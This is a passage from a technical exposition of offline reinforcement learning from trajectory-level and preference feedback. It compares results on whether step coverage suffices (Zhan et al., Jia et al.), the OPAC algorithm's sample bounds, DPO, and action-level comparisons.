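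Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether step coverage is enough, and both are correct because they make different assumptions about what produced the log. Zhan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that it is not enough. Even when step coverage is as low as 2, there are problems with additive rewards where every learner has a constant expected shortfall, however many comparisons the log contains. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that step coverage is enough, up to a polynomial factor in the horizon.

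### A log whose labels are all coin flips

The counterexample of Zhan and colleagues has one state and two actions, a and b, and only the last two steps affect the reward. Every logged trajectory takes b at exactly one of those two steps and a at all the others. Suppose the two possible trajectories are equally common, and consider two reward functions. One gives 1 for a and 0 for b at each of the last two steps, and the other swaps these rewards.

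| Last two actions | Share of the log | Total if a earns 1 | Total if b earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, a | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears in half of the log at each of the last two steps, so step coverage is 2 for the best policy under either reward function. But every logged trajectory earns a total reward of 1 under both. The judge therefore always compares two equally good trajectories and prefers each with probability 1/2, so the log has the same distribution whichever reward function is true.

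A policy that takes a on average k times in the last two steps earns k under one reward function and 2 − k under the other. Its shortfalls are therefore 2 − k and k, which add up to 2. So for any number of comparisons, the learner's expected shortfall is at least 1 under one of the two reward functions. Choosing the last two actions by coin flip gives an expected shortfall of exactly 1 under both, so no use of the data can improve on it in the worst case. The general inequality that Zhan and colleagues use gives a weaker lower bound of 1/2.

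Replacing the comparisons with exact total rewards would not help, since every logged total is 1. Recording the reward at each step would help, because a single trajectory would then show which action earns the 1. Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from trajectory feedback is intrinsically harder than learning from step feedback.

FREEHAND returns a reasonable policy here. If the two reward functions are the only candidates, FREEHAND keeps both in its confidence set and chooses the policy with the best worst case, which takes action a once on average. That policy earns 1 under either reward function, the same as the log. The coverage coefficient C_r is infinite because the wrong reward function makes no error on any logged pair but a large error on the target.

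The theorem also covers values of C between 1 and 2, but the construction is less natural there. In a problem with a single state, step coverage below 2 would reveal the optimal action at each step, because more than half of the logged trajectories would take it. Zhan and colleagues therefore add an easy starting state, and their lower bound shrinks in proportion to C − 1. Logged trajectories then start in the hard state more often than real episodes do (two thirds compared with half at C = 1.5), so no policy could have produced the log by acting in that environment. The counterexample with C = 2 doesn't have this problem.

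### Fitting step rewards to totals

Jia and colleagues start from a debate about training language models to reason. Process supervision labels every step of a solution, while outcome supervision labels only the result. Labeling steps takes a lot of human work, and the usual justification is that learning from outcomes alone should be much harder.

In their basic setting, a single logging policy μ produces every trajectory, and the log records each trajectory's total reward R, between 0 and 1. The true reward is additive. Their method turns this log into one with a reward at every step:

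1. Split the log into halves. On the first half, find the reward r̂ in the reward class that minimises the sum of (r(τ) − R)² over the trajectories, where r(τ) is the sum of the step rewards.
2. In the second half, assign the reward r̂(s, a) to each recorded state-action pair.
3. Give the second half to any offline algorithm that needs a reward at every step.

Let M be the number of rewards in the class, N the number of trajectories, and C_st(π) the step coverage of a policy π. Their Theorem 1 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

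|J(π; r̂) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C_st(π) · log(M/δ) / N).

The fitted rewards for individual steps need not be correct. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward at step 3 and subtracting 0.1 from every reward at step 4 leaves all the totals unchanged, so we cannot detect the change from the log. The theorem bounds the error in each policy's value, which such a change doesn't affect.

In the earlier example with twenty coin-flip actions, step coverage is 2 and trajectory coverage is about a million. The product H³ · C_st is 16,000, already much smaller than a million, and later work reduces the factor H³ to H.

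Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the data. That conclusion depends on the coverage assumption. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an online problem of dimension d that a learner can solve in about d²/ε² episodes if it sees the reward at each step, while a learner that sees only the total reward for each episode needs a number of episodes exponential in d.

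### Why errors cannot hide from a Markov policy

Least squares ensures that the error f = r⋆ − r̂ has a small total on typical logged trajectories, but the theorem also needs the total to be small on the target policy's trajectories. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, because errors at different steps can cancel. If an error of +1 at one step always appears in the log together with an error of −1 at another, their sum is zero and the learner can't detect either one. The estimated value would then be wrong for a target policy whose trajectories include only one of the errors, or the same one twice.

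The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma of Jia and colleagues rules this out when μ is a Markov policy. For every additive error f and every Markov policy π,

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C_st(π) · E_μ[f(τ)²],

where the subscript shows which policy produces τ. Their proof has three steps.

Once the state s at step h is known, a Markov policy's earlier actions don't affect what happens later, so the errors before and after s are independent. If two independent quantities have a nearly constant sum, each must be nearly constant, because their variances add. So if the total error is almost always close to zero, the error accumulated before reaching a commonly visited state s must be about the same amount, g(s), by every route, and the error still to come must be about −g(s).

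A step from state s to state s′ must then contribute about g(s′) − g(s) to the error. These differences telescope along a trajectory, so their total is close to zero as long as every step follows the pattern.

*Exceptions are rare for the target too.* Few steps in the log break the pattern, and such steps occur at most C_st times as often under the target policy as they appear in the log. Summing over H steps, the probability that the target's trajectory contains an exception is at most proportional to H · C_st. The other factor of H² comes from squaring the sum of H small errors.

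*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the proof and improves the dependence on the horizon. Theorem 1 requires only the average error, for which there is also a short argument.

Imagine an observer who knows the logging policy, the dynamics and the error function f, and who watches a logged episode while forecasting its total error. The forecast changes whenever the policy picks an action or the environment picks a state. Under a Markov policy, the forecast of the remaining error depends only on the current state, so the change caused by an action depends only on the state and action. Call this change A_h(s, a). Successive changes in a forecast are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final total, and

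E_μ[A₁²] + … + E_μ[A_H²] ≤ Var_μ f(τ).

The errors therefore cannot cancel out in the logged totals. If actions at any step change the forecast a lot, those totals must vary too.

Now suppose that the target policy π acts instead, while the observer keeps using the same forecasts. The environment's changes still average zero, because the dynamics are the same. The target's average error therefore differs from the log's by the sum of the average changes that its actions cause. Step coverage bounds each of these averages by √(C_st · E_μ[A_h²]), and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the H steps gives

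|E_π f(τ) − E_μ f(τ)| ≤ √(H · C_st · Var_μ f(τ)).

In the twenty-step example, suppose the learner misjudges the bonus for choosing a by x at every step. Each logged action shifts the forecast up or down by x/2, so the variance of the total is 20 · x²/4 = 5x². The bound is √(20 · 2 · 5x²), or about 14x, and the actual difference is 10x.

### What differs is the log

In the counterexample, the state never changes, but the last two actions are not independent. If the second-to-last action is a, the last is always b, and vice versa. An observer who has seen the first of these actions knows the second, so the forecast of the total error stays at zero. The log contains no episode in which a follows a, so we don't know how the forecast would change in that case.

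The log is an equal mixture of two deterministic policies, one that takes b at the second-to-last step and one that takes it at the last step. No single Markov policy can produce this mixture. To take each action equally often at each of the last two steps, a Markov policy would have to flip a fair coin at each one, so its log would contain all four action combinations equally often. Under the reward function where a earns 1, their totals would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, and 5/8 of the logged pairs would differ in total reward.

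With such a log, the learner could check whether the trajectory with more a's usually wins. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, it wins 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. A majority vote over 100 logged pairs would pick the wrong reward function in fewer than one log in 10,000. So an impossible problem becomes easy when the log combines actions differently, even though each action appears as often at each step as before.

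The two results only appear to conflict, because Zhan and colleagues allow the log to come from any distribution over trajectories, while Jia and colleagues assume a single Markov logging policy. Jia and colleagues do not discuss the counterexample, but this explanation follows from their proof, which uses the Markov property at the point where the counterexample violates it.

A log from a single policy is not enough, because a policy with memory could produce the same log by taking the opposite of its previous action at the last step. Adding the previous action to the state would make that policy Markov. But the target policy would then take a in the state "previous action was a", a combination that never appears in the log, so step coverage would be infinite. The theorem of Jia and colleagues would apply but give no useful guarantee.

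The same distinction matters for Proposition 2 of Zhan and colleagues, which states that step coverage can equal C while trajectory coverage equals C^H. Their proof uses a log like the one in the counterexample. That log contains no trajectory that the target produces, so its trajectory coverage is infinite, not C^H. The proposition is still correct, as the earlier single-state example with independent actions shows.

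Both logs have poor trajectory coverage, but the lemma still applies to the one whose actions are independent, so a moderate amount of data is enough to learn an additive reward. The other log contains only certain combinations of actions, and more data of the same kind may not help.

### From totals to comparisons

To extend the lemma to preferences, Jia and colleagues join the two trajectories of a pair into one episode of 2H steps and reverse the sign of the error in the second half. The joined episode's total error then equals the error in the reward difference between the two trajectories. A Markov policy still produces the joined episode, so the lemma applies directly.

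The learner now fits r̂ by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Let V be the largest possible total reward. For any two policies π and π′, their Theorem 4 bounds the average absolute error in the reward difference between a trajectory of π and a trajectory of π′ by

c · H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N),

where C is the larger of the two policies' step coverages. (The theorem as printed has the number of policies inside the logarithm, but the proof gives the number of rewards, M.)

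The factor V · e^(2V) is about 4.9 billion at V = 10, compared with 22,000 for the curvature constant κ in FREEHAND's bound. Jia and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as fundamental to the Bradley–Terry model. But the size of this factor comes from an earlier lemma about maximum likelihood, and replacing trajectory coverage with step coverage does not require a factor this large.

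In fact, step coverage can go directly into FREEHAND's guarantee. Suppose that rewards are additive, the same Markov policy μ produced both sides of every pair, and μ is also the reference. The numerator of C_r is then the difference between the target's average error and the log's, which the forecasting argument bounds. The denominator is the typical error on a logged pair, which is √(2 · Var_μ f(τ)). Dividing gives

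C_r ≤ √(H · C_st / 2).

In the twenty-step example, this bound is about 4.5 and the true value is about 3.2, while the square root of trajectory coverage is 1,024. With such a log, the number of comparisons FREEHAND needs grows in proportion to H · C_st, with no change to the algorithm. The two sides of the log can also come from different Markov policies. If μ₁ is the reference and step coverage is measured against μ₀, the same argument gives C_r ≤ √(H · C_st).

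### Covering one policy or all of them

The bound in Theorem 1 depends on the step coverage of the policy the learner is evaluating. Without pessimism, the learner may choose a policy that the log covers poorly. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for their three-step method therefore depends on the largest step coverage of any policy in the class, known as all-policy coverage.

All-policy coverage can be large even for a well-designed log. With one state and ten actions, at least one action makes up no more than a tenth of the log, so the policy that always takes it has a step coverage of at least 10. In the earlier problem where reaching a certain state takes twenty right choices in a row, a log of random actions gives an all-policy coverage of at least about a million, even if the optimal policy never goes near that state.

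Pessimism removes this dependence, as it did for FREEHAND. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues adapt ARMOR, an earlier pessimistic algorithm for logs with step rewards. The adapted version works much like FREEHAND-transition, but each candidate model contains both dynamics and a reward, and its score is the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions minus the squared errors in the recorded totals. The shortfall is at most of order

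√(H³ · C_st(π⋆) · log(M/δ) / N),

where π⋆ is the optimal policy and M is now the number of candidate models. Only the optimal policy's coverage appears. Some dependence on it is unavoidable, since even with recorded step rewards a learner can need on the order of C_st(π⋆)/ε² trajectories.

This guarantee applies to recorded totals. For comparisons, the bound on C_r in the previous section gives a similar one for FREEHAND. Ren and Xie also prove a similar guarantee for comparisons for their algorithm, OPAC, again assuming that a single Markov policy produced the log.

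### Logs pooled from several policies

Many real records come from more than one decision-maker. Suppose two clinics treat the same illness over two days. One gives a drug only on the first day, and the other only on the second. Suppose the state recorded on the second day doesn't show whether a patient has already had the drug.

Every patient in the pooled records received exactly one dose, half of them on the first day and half on the second. Step coverage is measured separately for each day, condition and treatment, so it is only 2 for a policy of treating on both days, even though no patient was treated on both. If the effects of the doses add up, comparing these patients can show whether an early dose works better than a late one, but not whether the drug is better than no treatment.

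The solution is to measure step coverage separately for each policy that contributed to the log. Suppose that both sides of each pair come independently from the same pooled log, which is also the reference. Let w_k be the fraction of trajectories that Markov policy k produced, and let C_k be the target's step coverage measured against policy k alone. The variance of the error in the pooled log is at least w_k times its variance under policy k, plus w_k times the squared difference between the two averages. The forecasting argument then gives

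C_r² ≤ H · C_k / (2w_k)

for every k, so the policy with the smallest C_k/w_k determines the bound. For example, if ten policies contributed equally and one of them covers the target well, the bound on the required number of comparisons is ten times what it would be for that policy's data alone. For the two clinics, C_k is infinite for both policies, so the formula gives no guarantee.

A small amount of randomised behaviour can make such a log usable. If 1% of the episodes in the original counterexample came from a policy that flips a fair coin at each of the last two steps, C_r² would fall from infinity to 100. If all the episodes came from that policy, C_r² would be 1. The learner would therefore need about a hundred times as many comparisons as with fully random data, but it could find the best policy.

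FREEHAND doesn't require a record of which policy produced each trajectory, because the bound applies to the pooled log. Checking the coverage does require this record, or some other way to see which combinations of actions occur. One warning sign is that earlier actions help predict the next action even given the current state, which cannot happen under a single Markov policy.

### Direct preference optimization

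Jia and colleagues also apply their lemma to direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023. DPO fits a policy to the comparisons directly, without first estimating a reward. Its objective is the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. (This is a policy to stay close to, which has a different purpose from FREEHAND's reference distribution.) In an environment with deterministic dynamics, the best policy for this objective satisfies

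π(τ) ∝ π_ref(τ) · e^(r⋆(τ)/β),

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the actions in τ. Rearranging shows that the reward of a trajectory is β · log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) plus a constant. The constant cancels in comparisons, so each candidate policy implies a prediction for every label, and DPO picks the policy under which the recorded labels are most probable.

The logarithm turns the products into sums, so the reward that a candidate policy implies is additive across steps. Jia and colleagues also assume that π_ref, a Markov policy, produced the logged data. The lemma therefore applies. The resulting bound on the shortfall in the penalised objective has the same form as in Theorem 4, but it uses all-policy step coverage, and the number of candidate policies replaces the number of rewards. Most earlier bounds for methods of this kind used coverage of whole trajectories.

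All-policy coverage appears because DPO does not use pessimism. The theorem also assumes that |log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| is at most V/β for every candidate policy and every trajectory. With deterministic dynamics, this limits trajectory coverage to e^(V/β), or about 22,000 if V = 1 and β = 0.1. So trajectory coverage must be finite, although it no longer determines how much data the learner needs.

For language models, the result brings no improvement when each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text. Step coverage and trajectory coverage are then equal, because the state contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest robotics as a better application, because different sequences of movements can lead to the same physical state.

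### Rewards that are not sums

For trajectory-wise rewards, even a log from one Markov policy may not be enough. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case in their Theorem 3. If trajectory coverage can be as large as C, then for any learner there is a problem on which its expected shortfall is at least of the order of

the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/N).

FREEHAND's upper bound scales as √(C_tr/N), so for large N it nearly matches the lower bound in its dependence on coverage and the number of comparisons.

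For C ≥ 2, the proof uses a log with two trajectories. One takes a at every step and has probability 1/C, while the other takes b at every step. Every possible trajectory is worth 1/2 except the all-a trajectory, which is worth either 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x. Only pairs that contain both logged trajectories help distinguish the two cases, and fewer than 2/C of the pairs do. With C = 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, there are about 20 such pairs. For the effect of x on their labels to reach one standard deviation of the noise, x must be at least about 0.45.

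In this example, the trajectory and step coverage coefficients both equal C. A fraction 1/C of the logged episodes take a at every step and the rest never take it, so a's share at each step is also 1/C. The theorem therefore shows that the dependence on C is necessary, but not that a small step coverage coefficient would be insufficient.

Ren and Xie study tasks in which a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the reward is the product of the step results instead of their sum. They construct such problems with deterministic dynamics and a step coverage of at most 2, and prove that any offline learner needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. With H = 20 steps, that is 262,144 trajectories.

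A combination lock shows why covering each step may not be enough. Suppose that each step offers two actions, only one sequence of twenty actions opens the lock, and the log consists of random attempts. At each step, each action appears in half of the attempts, so step coverage is 2. But nearly every attempt fails, and a failure rules out only the sequence that was tried. An attempt with nineteen correct actions gets the same result as one with none, so the learner cannot combine partial successes from different trajectories.

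The theorem assumes that the learner sees whether each trajectory succeeded. Comparisons do not make the problem easier, because anyone who knew both trajectories' results could generate the preference label. At twenty steps, the learner would still need at least 131,072 comparisons, since each one involves two trajectories.

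## OPAC: what one judgement per trajectory costs in data

Trajectory labels contain enough information to learn an additive reward if a single Markov policy produced the log and the log covers each step well. Ren and Xie determine how many more trajectories the learner needs because the step rewards are missing, using an algorithm called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic) and a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. They begin with numerical scores and then turn to preferences. Each trajectory has one score Y, whose average is the trajectory's total reward. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and totals and scores lie between 0 and H.

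### The loop

OPAC maintains a policy and a critic. The critic is a function f_h(s, a) that estimates the reward from step h onward if the policy takes action a in state s. OPAC needs no model of the dynamics, unlike FREEHAND-transition.

In each round, OPAC takes the current policy π and chooses a critic f and a step-wise reward r together. It minimises the sum of three quantities, with a weight β on the last two:

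1. The estimated advantage of π over the log. At each logged state, this is the critic's average over the actions π would take, minus its value for the logged action, summed over the steps.
2. The Bellman error, which measures how far f_h(s, a) is from r_h(s, a) plus the critic's value of the next state.
3. The label error, which is the average of (Y − r(τ))² over the log.

The first quantity makes the learner pessimistic. With the correct critic, it would equal J(π) minus the logging policy's value, up to sampling error. Minimising it selects the critic least favourable to π, while the other two quantities keep that critic and its reward consistent with the data. The logging policy serves the same purpose as FREEHAND's reference distribution, so a constant added to all rewards cancels.

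The squared Bellman error needs a correction when transitions are random. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The correct critic value is 5, but its squared error is 25 whichever state follows. OPAC therefore subtracts the smallest squared error that any critic in the class achieves on the same targets, which leaves about zero for the correct critic.

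OPAC then updates the policy with exponential weights, multiplying the probability of each action by e^(f(s, a)/η) and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. With two actions, rewards totalling at most 10 and 10,000 planned rounds, the recommended η is about 425. If the critic rates one action a point above the other in every round, that action's probability rises from 50% to 91% after 1,000 rounds. At the end, OPAC returns a mixture of the K policies, meaning that one is picked at random and followed for the whole episode.

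### Why it works, and what it assumes

The proof splits the shortfall into errors that the learner can control separately. With exponential weights, no fixed policy beats the learner's policies by more than H²√(log|A|/(2K)) on average over the rounds, as measured by the critics, where |A| is the number of actions. Step coverage bounds how much the critic's Bellman errors grow from the logged data to the target policy. The change-of-measure lemma does the same for errors in the fitted reward, if the logging policy is Markov. Pessimism limits the learned policy's errors because the true reward and a nearly correct critic are among the candidates, so the selected critic can overstate the policy's advantage only slightly.

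Ren and Xie make three assumptions about the function classes:

- The reward class contains the true reward.
- For every policy, the critic class contains a function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation under the true reward.
- For every policy, critic and candidate reward, the critic class nearly contains the function r_h(s, a) plus the expected value of the next state. This is Bellman completeness.

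Completeness is the most demanding of these because it must hold for every candidate reward, including the wrong ones. At the last step there is no next state, so the critic class has to contain the last-step reward of every candidate. One step earlier, it has to contain the sum of each candidate reward and each possible expected continuation value. A table with one entry per state and action satisfies this automatically, but a neural network may not.

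If the assumptions hold exactly and K is at least the number of trajectories N, then with high probability

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ c · H² · √(C_st/N), up to logarithms,

where C_st is the step coverage of the optimal policy π⋆. A shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of H⁴C_st/ε² trajectories.

This formula leaves out some difficulties in running the algorithm. With H = 50 and two actions, reducing the exponential-weights error alone to 5 takes about 87,000 rounds, and each round requires a joint search over critics and rewards. The β that gives the stated rate also depends on C_st, which the learner doesn't know. If the learner sets β without C_st, the same proof gives a number of trajectories proportional to C_st² instead of C_st.

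The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of policies, which the loop builds from sums of earlier critics. If the critics are linear in d features, their sums are too, so this logarithm is of order d. In a general class, the number of possible sums can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, K. In that case the logarithm grows like K, and the bound is useless when K is at least N. Running about √N rounds would still give a guarantee, but the shortfall would shrink only like N^(−1/4).

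### The two-action chain

For the lower bound, Ren and Xie use a problem with one state per step and two actions, which leaves almost nothing to learn except the reward. At each step, one action earns (1 + Δ)/2 on average and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner does not know which is which. The logging policy picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step, so step coverage is 2. The score is either 0 or H, and the probability of H is set so that the average score equals the total reward.

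Their theorem shows that, for large enough H and N, every learner has an expected shortfall of at least H²/(1024√N) on some chain of this kind. To keep the shortfall below ε, the number of trajectories therefore has to grow like H⁴/ε². They cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² by Xie and co-workers (2021) for learners given the reward at every step, which is smaller by a factor of H. If H is 50 and the acceptable shortfall is 5, a tenth of the largest possible total, the formulas give 250,000 and 5,000 trajectories, ignoring constants.

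Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor to compressing H reward signals into one label. The chain makes this easier to examine because a simple learner can solve it by picking, at each step, the action whose trajectories had the higher average label. The table shows how many trajectories this learner needs at H = 50 to keep its expected shortfall below 0.5 for any Δ, assuming each step's reward is randomly 0 or 1.

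| What the log records | Trajectories needed | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| The reward at each step | 290 | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those rewards | 14,500 | H³/ε² |
| One score, either 0 or 50 | 720,000 | H⁴/ε² |

Recording only the sum multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 50, because the noise of 49 other steps obscures the effect of each action. Replacing the sum with an all-or-nothing score multiplies it by another 50. This second increase comes from the noise in the score rather than the missing step rewards, since a score of 0 or 50 has a standard deviation of 25, while the sum has one of about 3.5. If the log recorded each trajectory's exact expected total, about 50 trajectories would usually be enough, since each would give one exact equation in about 50 unknowns. The H⁴ bound is therefore a worst case over all unbiased scores between 0 and H, and more precise scores can require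 far fewer trajectories.

With step rewards, the chain is easier than the H³ bound suggests, because the bound comes from problems where the learner must also cope with uncertain transitions, and the chain has no random transitions.

### How closely the bounds match

Ren and Xie describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. One of these factors is log M, where M is the number of candidate rewards. It isn't small on the chain, because the lower-bound proof uses at least e^(H/8) different rewards, which makes log M at least H/8. With this factor included, the upper bound for the chain is of order H⁵/ε². With only two candidates, the upper bound is of order H⁴/ε², but the chain then needs only about H³/ε² trajectories. A gap of one factor of H remains in both cases.

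The gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from the critic. The part of the upper bound due to fitting the reward is of order H^(3/2) · √(C_st · log M/N), which matches the lower bound on the chain, where log M is proportional to H.

OPAC's bound on the number of trajectories improves on that of Jia and colleagues, who scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. On OPAC's scale of 0 to H, their error bound for the fitted reward is H times larger, so H^(3/2) becomes H^(5/2) and the number of trajectories grows like H⁵C_st/ε². OPAC's bound grows like H⁴, which is 50 times smaller at H = 50. The improvement comes from the sharper change-of-measure lemma of Yuan and colleagues, which reduces the reward part from H⁵ to H³. The critic's errors raise the total to H⁴.

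Like the pessimistic method of Jia and colleagues, OPAC needs the logged data to cover only the comparator policy, but it doesn't require a class of transition models.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar algorithm for a learner that can collect new trajectories. Like OPAC, it chooses a critic and a reward together, but it favours pairs that make the achievable reward high, so that the learner explores. When each trajectory's total reward is between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, times a measure of the size of the function classes. Here C_cov is the step coverage of the best possible log for that environment, in the worst case over policies. On OPAC's reward scale, the H³ becomes H⁵. The joint choice matters online because a learner that fits the reward first and is optimistic only about the critic can get stuck on policies whose trajectories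 never contain evidence of the mistake in the reward.

### From scores to preferences

The preference version of OPAC changes only the label error, replacing squared error with logistic loss, the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The log now contains N pairs of trajectories, all drawn independently from the same logging policy. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, with each reward difference multiplied by γ, which sets how sensitive the judge is to reward. Earlier sections set γ to 1. The critic still learns from all 2N trajectories, since the advantage and the Bellman error require no labels.

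Theorem 3 of Ren and Xie bounds the shortfall, up to logarithms, by a constant times

√(1 + 1/α_C) · [H² · √(C_st/N) + √(c_C · H · C_st/N)].

The paper emphasises that the leading dependence on H and coverage is the same as for scores when the comparison model is treated as fixed. But both α_C and c_C depend on H, because the range of possible reward differences grows with the horizon.

The constant c_C has little effect. It measures how widely the log-likelihood can vary, and it grows only in proportion to γH. At γ = 1 and H = 50 it is at most about 235, so the second term in the brackets is less than a twentieth of the first.

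The constant α_C is a different matter. Its definition uses the smallest slope of the link function on the whole range from −H to H, which gives

1/α_C = (2/γ²) · (2 + e^(γH) + e^(−γH)).

At γ = 1, this is twice the curvature constant κ, so the bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to κ. This improves on the κ² in FREEHAND's theorem, but the bound still grows exponentially with the horizon. The table shows 1 + 1/α_C, the factor by which the number of comparisons exceeds H⁴C_st/ε².

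| Horizon | Factor at γ = 1 | Factor at γ = 2.4/H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44,000 | 456 |
| 20 | 970 million | 1,820 |
| 50 | 10²² | 11,400 |

In the last column, γ shrinks like 1/H, which prevents the exponential growth. γH then stays constant and 1/α_C grows only like H², so the number of comparisons grows like H⁶. Setting γ to 2.4/H gives nearly the smallest factor. A judge with this γ responds to the average reward per step instead of the total. The best possible trajectory beats the worst 92% of the time at any horizon, but at H = 50 a difference of one point in the total changes the probability only from 50% to 51.2%.

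*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* uses this scaling implicitly by fixing the judge's sensitivity and keeping totals between 0 and 1. Its preference bound therefore has no factor exponential in H, although its constant depends on the sensitivity.

#### Is the exponential real?

For a judge with fixed γ, some exponential growth is unavoidable, even when a single Markov policy produces both sides of every pair. Suppose the first action of an episode chooses between a safe option and a gamble. The gamble leads with equal probability to a state that earns 1 at each of the next 20 steps or to one that earns nothing. The safe option earns either 0.45 or 0.55 at each of those steps, and the learner doesn't know which. So the gamble earns 10 on average, and the safe option earns 9 or 11.

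The logging policy picks each option half the time, so step coverage is at most 2. At γ = 1, the judge almost always prefers a won gamble to the safe option and the safe option to a lost gamble, whether the safe option is worth 9 or 11. The learner can tell these two values apart only from upsets, where the judge prefers the worse trajectory, and these occur about once in 28,500 comparisons. A log of 5,000 comparisons has an 84% chance of containing no upsets, and then the learner can only guess. Doubling the horizon would roughly square the number of comparisons required, since the rate of upsets falls like e^(−H/2). With exact scores, one safe episode would be enough to show whether the safe option is worth 9 or 11.

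At γ = 0.12 (2.4/20), the judge makes more mistakes but the labels are more useful. A safe option worth 9 now beats a won gamble in 21% of comparisons, and a safe option worth 11 does so in 25%. About 4,200 comparisons would be enough to identify the better option in 99% of logs.

In many logs, the returns of compared trajectories differ by less than the theorem allows for. If the right action at each step of the chain earns 1 and the wrong one 0, 73% of pairs of random 50-step trajectories differ by at most 5 points. For those pairs, the reciprocal of the link function's slope is at most about 150, while the theorem uses its value at a difference of 50, which is about 5 × 10²¹.

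### When every step has to succeed

So far the target has been the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie also study tasks where the learner maximises another known function of them. Their hardest case is the all-success objective, the product of the step results, which was also the objective in the earlier combination lock.

With 30 steps, the lower bound of 2^(H−2) trajectories is about 268 million. The proof compares two possible codes. Their logs differ only if one of the random attempts matches one of the two codes, and each attempt does so with probability 2/2³⁰. A log of a million attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a success. If the log recorded which steps succeeded, a single attempt would be enough to work out the whole code, because a failed step means the other action is right.

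### Two coefficients for learnable cases

To separate such cases from easier ones, Ren and Xie define two coefficients. They write σ for the rule that combines step rewards into an outcome; it has nothing to do with the sigmoid. The reward process coefficient κ_μ(σ), which is also unrelated to the curvature constant κ, is the largest value, over all pairs of different candidate rewards r and r′, of

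Σ_h E[(r_h − r′_h)²] / E[(R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))²].

Here R(τ; r) is the outcome of trajectory τ under r, and both averages are over the log. The coefficient is large if two rewards can differ a lot at individual steps and still predict almost the same outcomes.

A softer version of the lock shows how much it can vary. Suppose the right action at each of 30 steps always succeeds, and the wrong action fails with some fixed probability. The trajectory succeeds if every step does. The logged actions are random. Each candidate reward is the success probability implied by one possible code.

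| Chance that a wrong action fails | κ_μ(σ) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 50% | 5 million |
| 100% (the lock) | 16 billion |

A random attempt makes about 15 wrong choices. If each wrong choice has a 2% chance of causing failure, the attempt still succeeds about 74% of the time, and each choice has a visible effect on the success rate. If the chance is 50%, almost every attempt fails, and correcting one choice makes little difference to the outcome.

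The Bellman inverse coefficient χ_μ(σ) measures a similar loss inside the critic. It is a ratio with the same numerator, but its denominator contains the squared differences between the critic's one-step targets under r and r′, and the coefficient is the worst case of this ratio over policies and critics. For a sum, the target is the step reward plus the expected future value, so a change in the reward changes the target by the same amount and χ_μ(σ) = 1. For a product, the target is the step reward times the expected chance of later success. If that chance is 0.1, the target changes by a tenth as much as the reward, and χ_μ(σ) can reach 100. In the soft lock with a 2% chance of failure, the probability of later success is at least 0.55, so χ_μ(σ) is at most about 3.2 if every critic's estimates also stay above that limit.

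Their Theorem 6 covers rules that OPAC can apply one step at a time, with an outcome that is linear in the future value. For outcomes between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithms and a factor for how sharply the rule responds to step rewards, the shortfall is of order

√(κ_μ(σ) · H² · C_st/N) + √(χ_μ(σ) · H⁴/N).

The soft lock with a 2% chance of failure is therefore learnable from a number of trajectories that grows polynomially with 1/ε. The theorem requires numerical scores and a known combining rule, so it doesn't cover a judge who forms an overall impression in some unknown way.

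A large κ_μ(σ) doesn't prove that a problem is hard. For an ordinary sum, κ_μ(σ) is infinite if the class contains two rewards that differ at single steps but give the same totals. OPAC's first theorem still applies, because it requires accurate policy values but not accurate step rewards. The general theorem also gives a looser bound than the theorem for sums on the two-action chain, even though both coefficients equal 1 there if only the right actions are unknown. For totals between 0 and H, the general bound is of order H⁸/ε², compared with H⁴/ε² for sums.

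## Comparing single actions instead of trajectories

A comparison of two trajectories does not show which steps made one better, and much of the data required by the earlier guarantees is needed to identify those steps. FREEHAND-action, the last algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, instead learns from labels that compare two actions in a single state.

### The algorithm

The true reward is additive here, and the log holds N comparisons for each of the H steps. A comparison at step h consists of a state s, two actions a₀ and a₁, and a label o that is 1 if the judge preferred a₁. Let Q⋆_h(s, a) be the expected total reward from step h onward if the policy takes action a in state s and acts optimally at every later step. The judge's choices follow

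P(o = 1 | s, a₀, a₁) = Φ(Q⋆_h(s, a₁) − Q⋆_h(s, a₀)).

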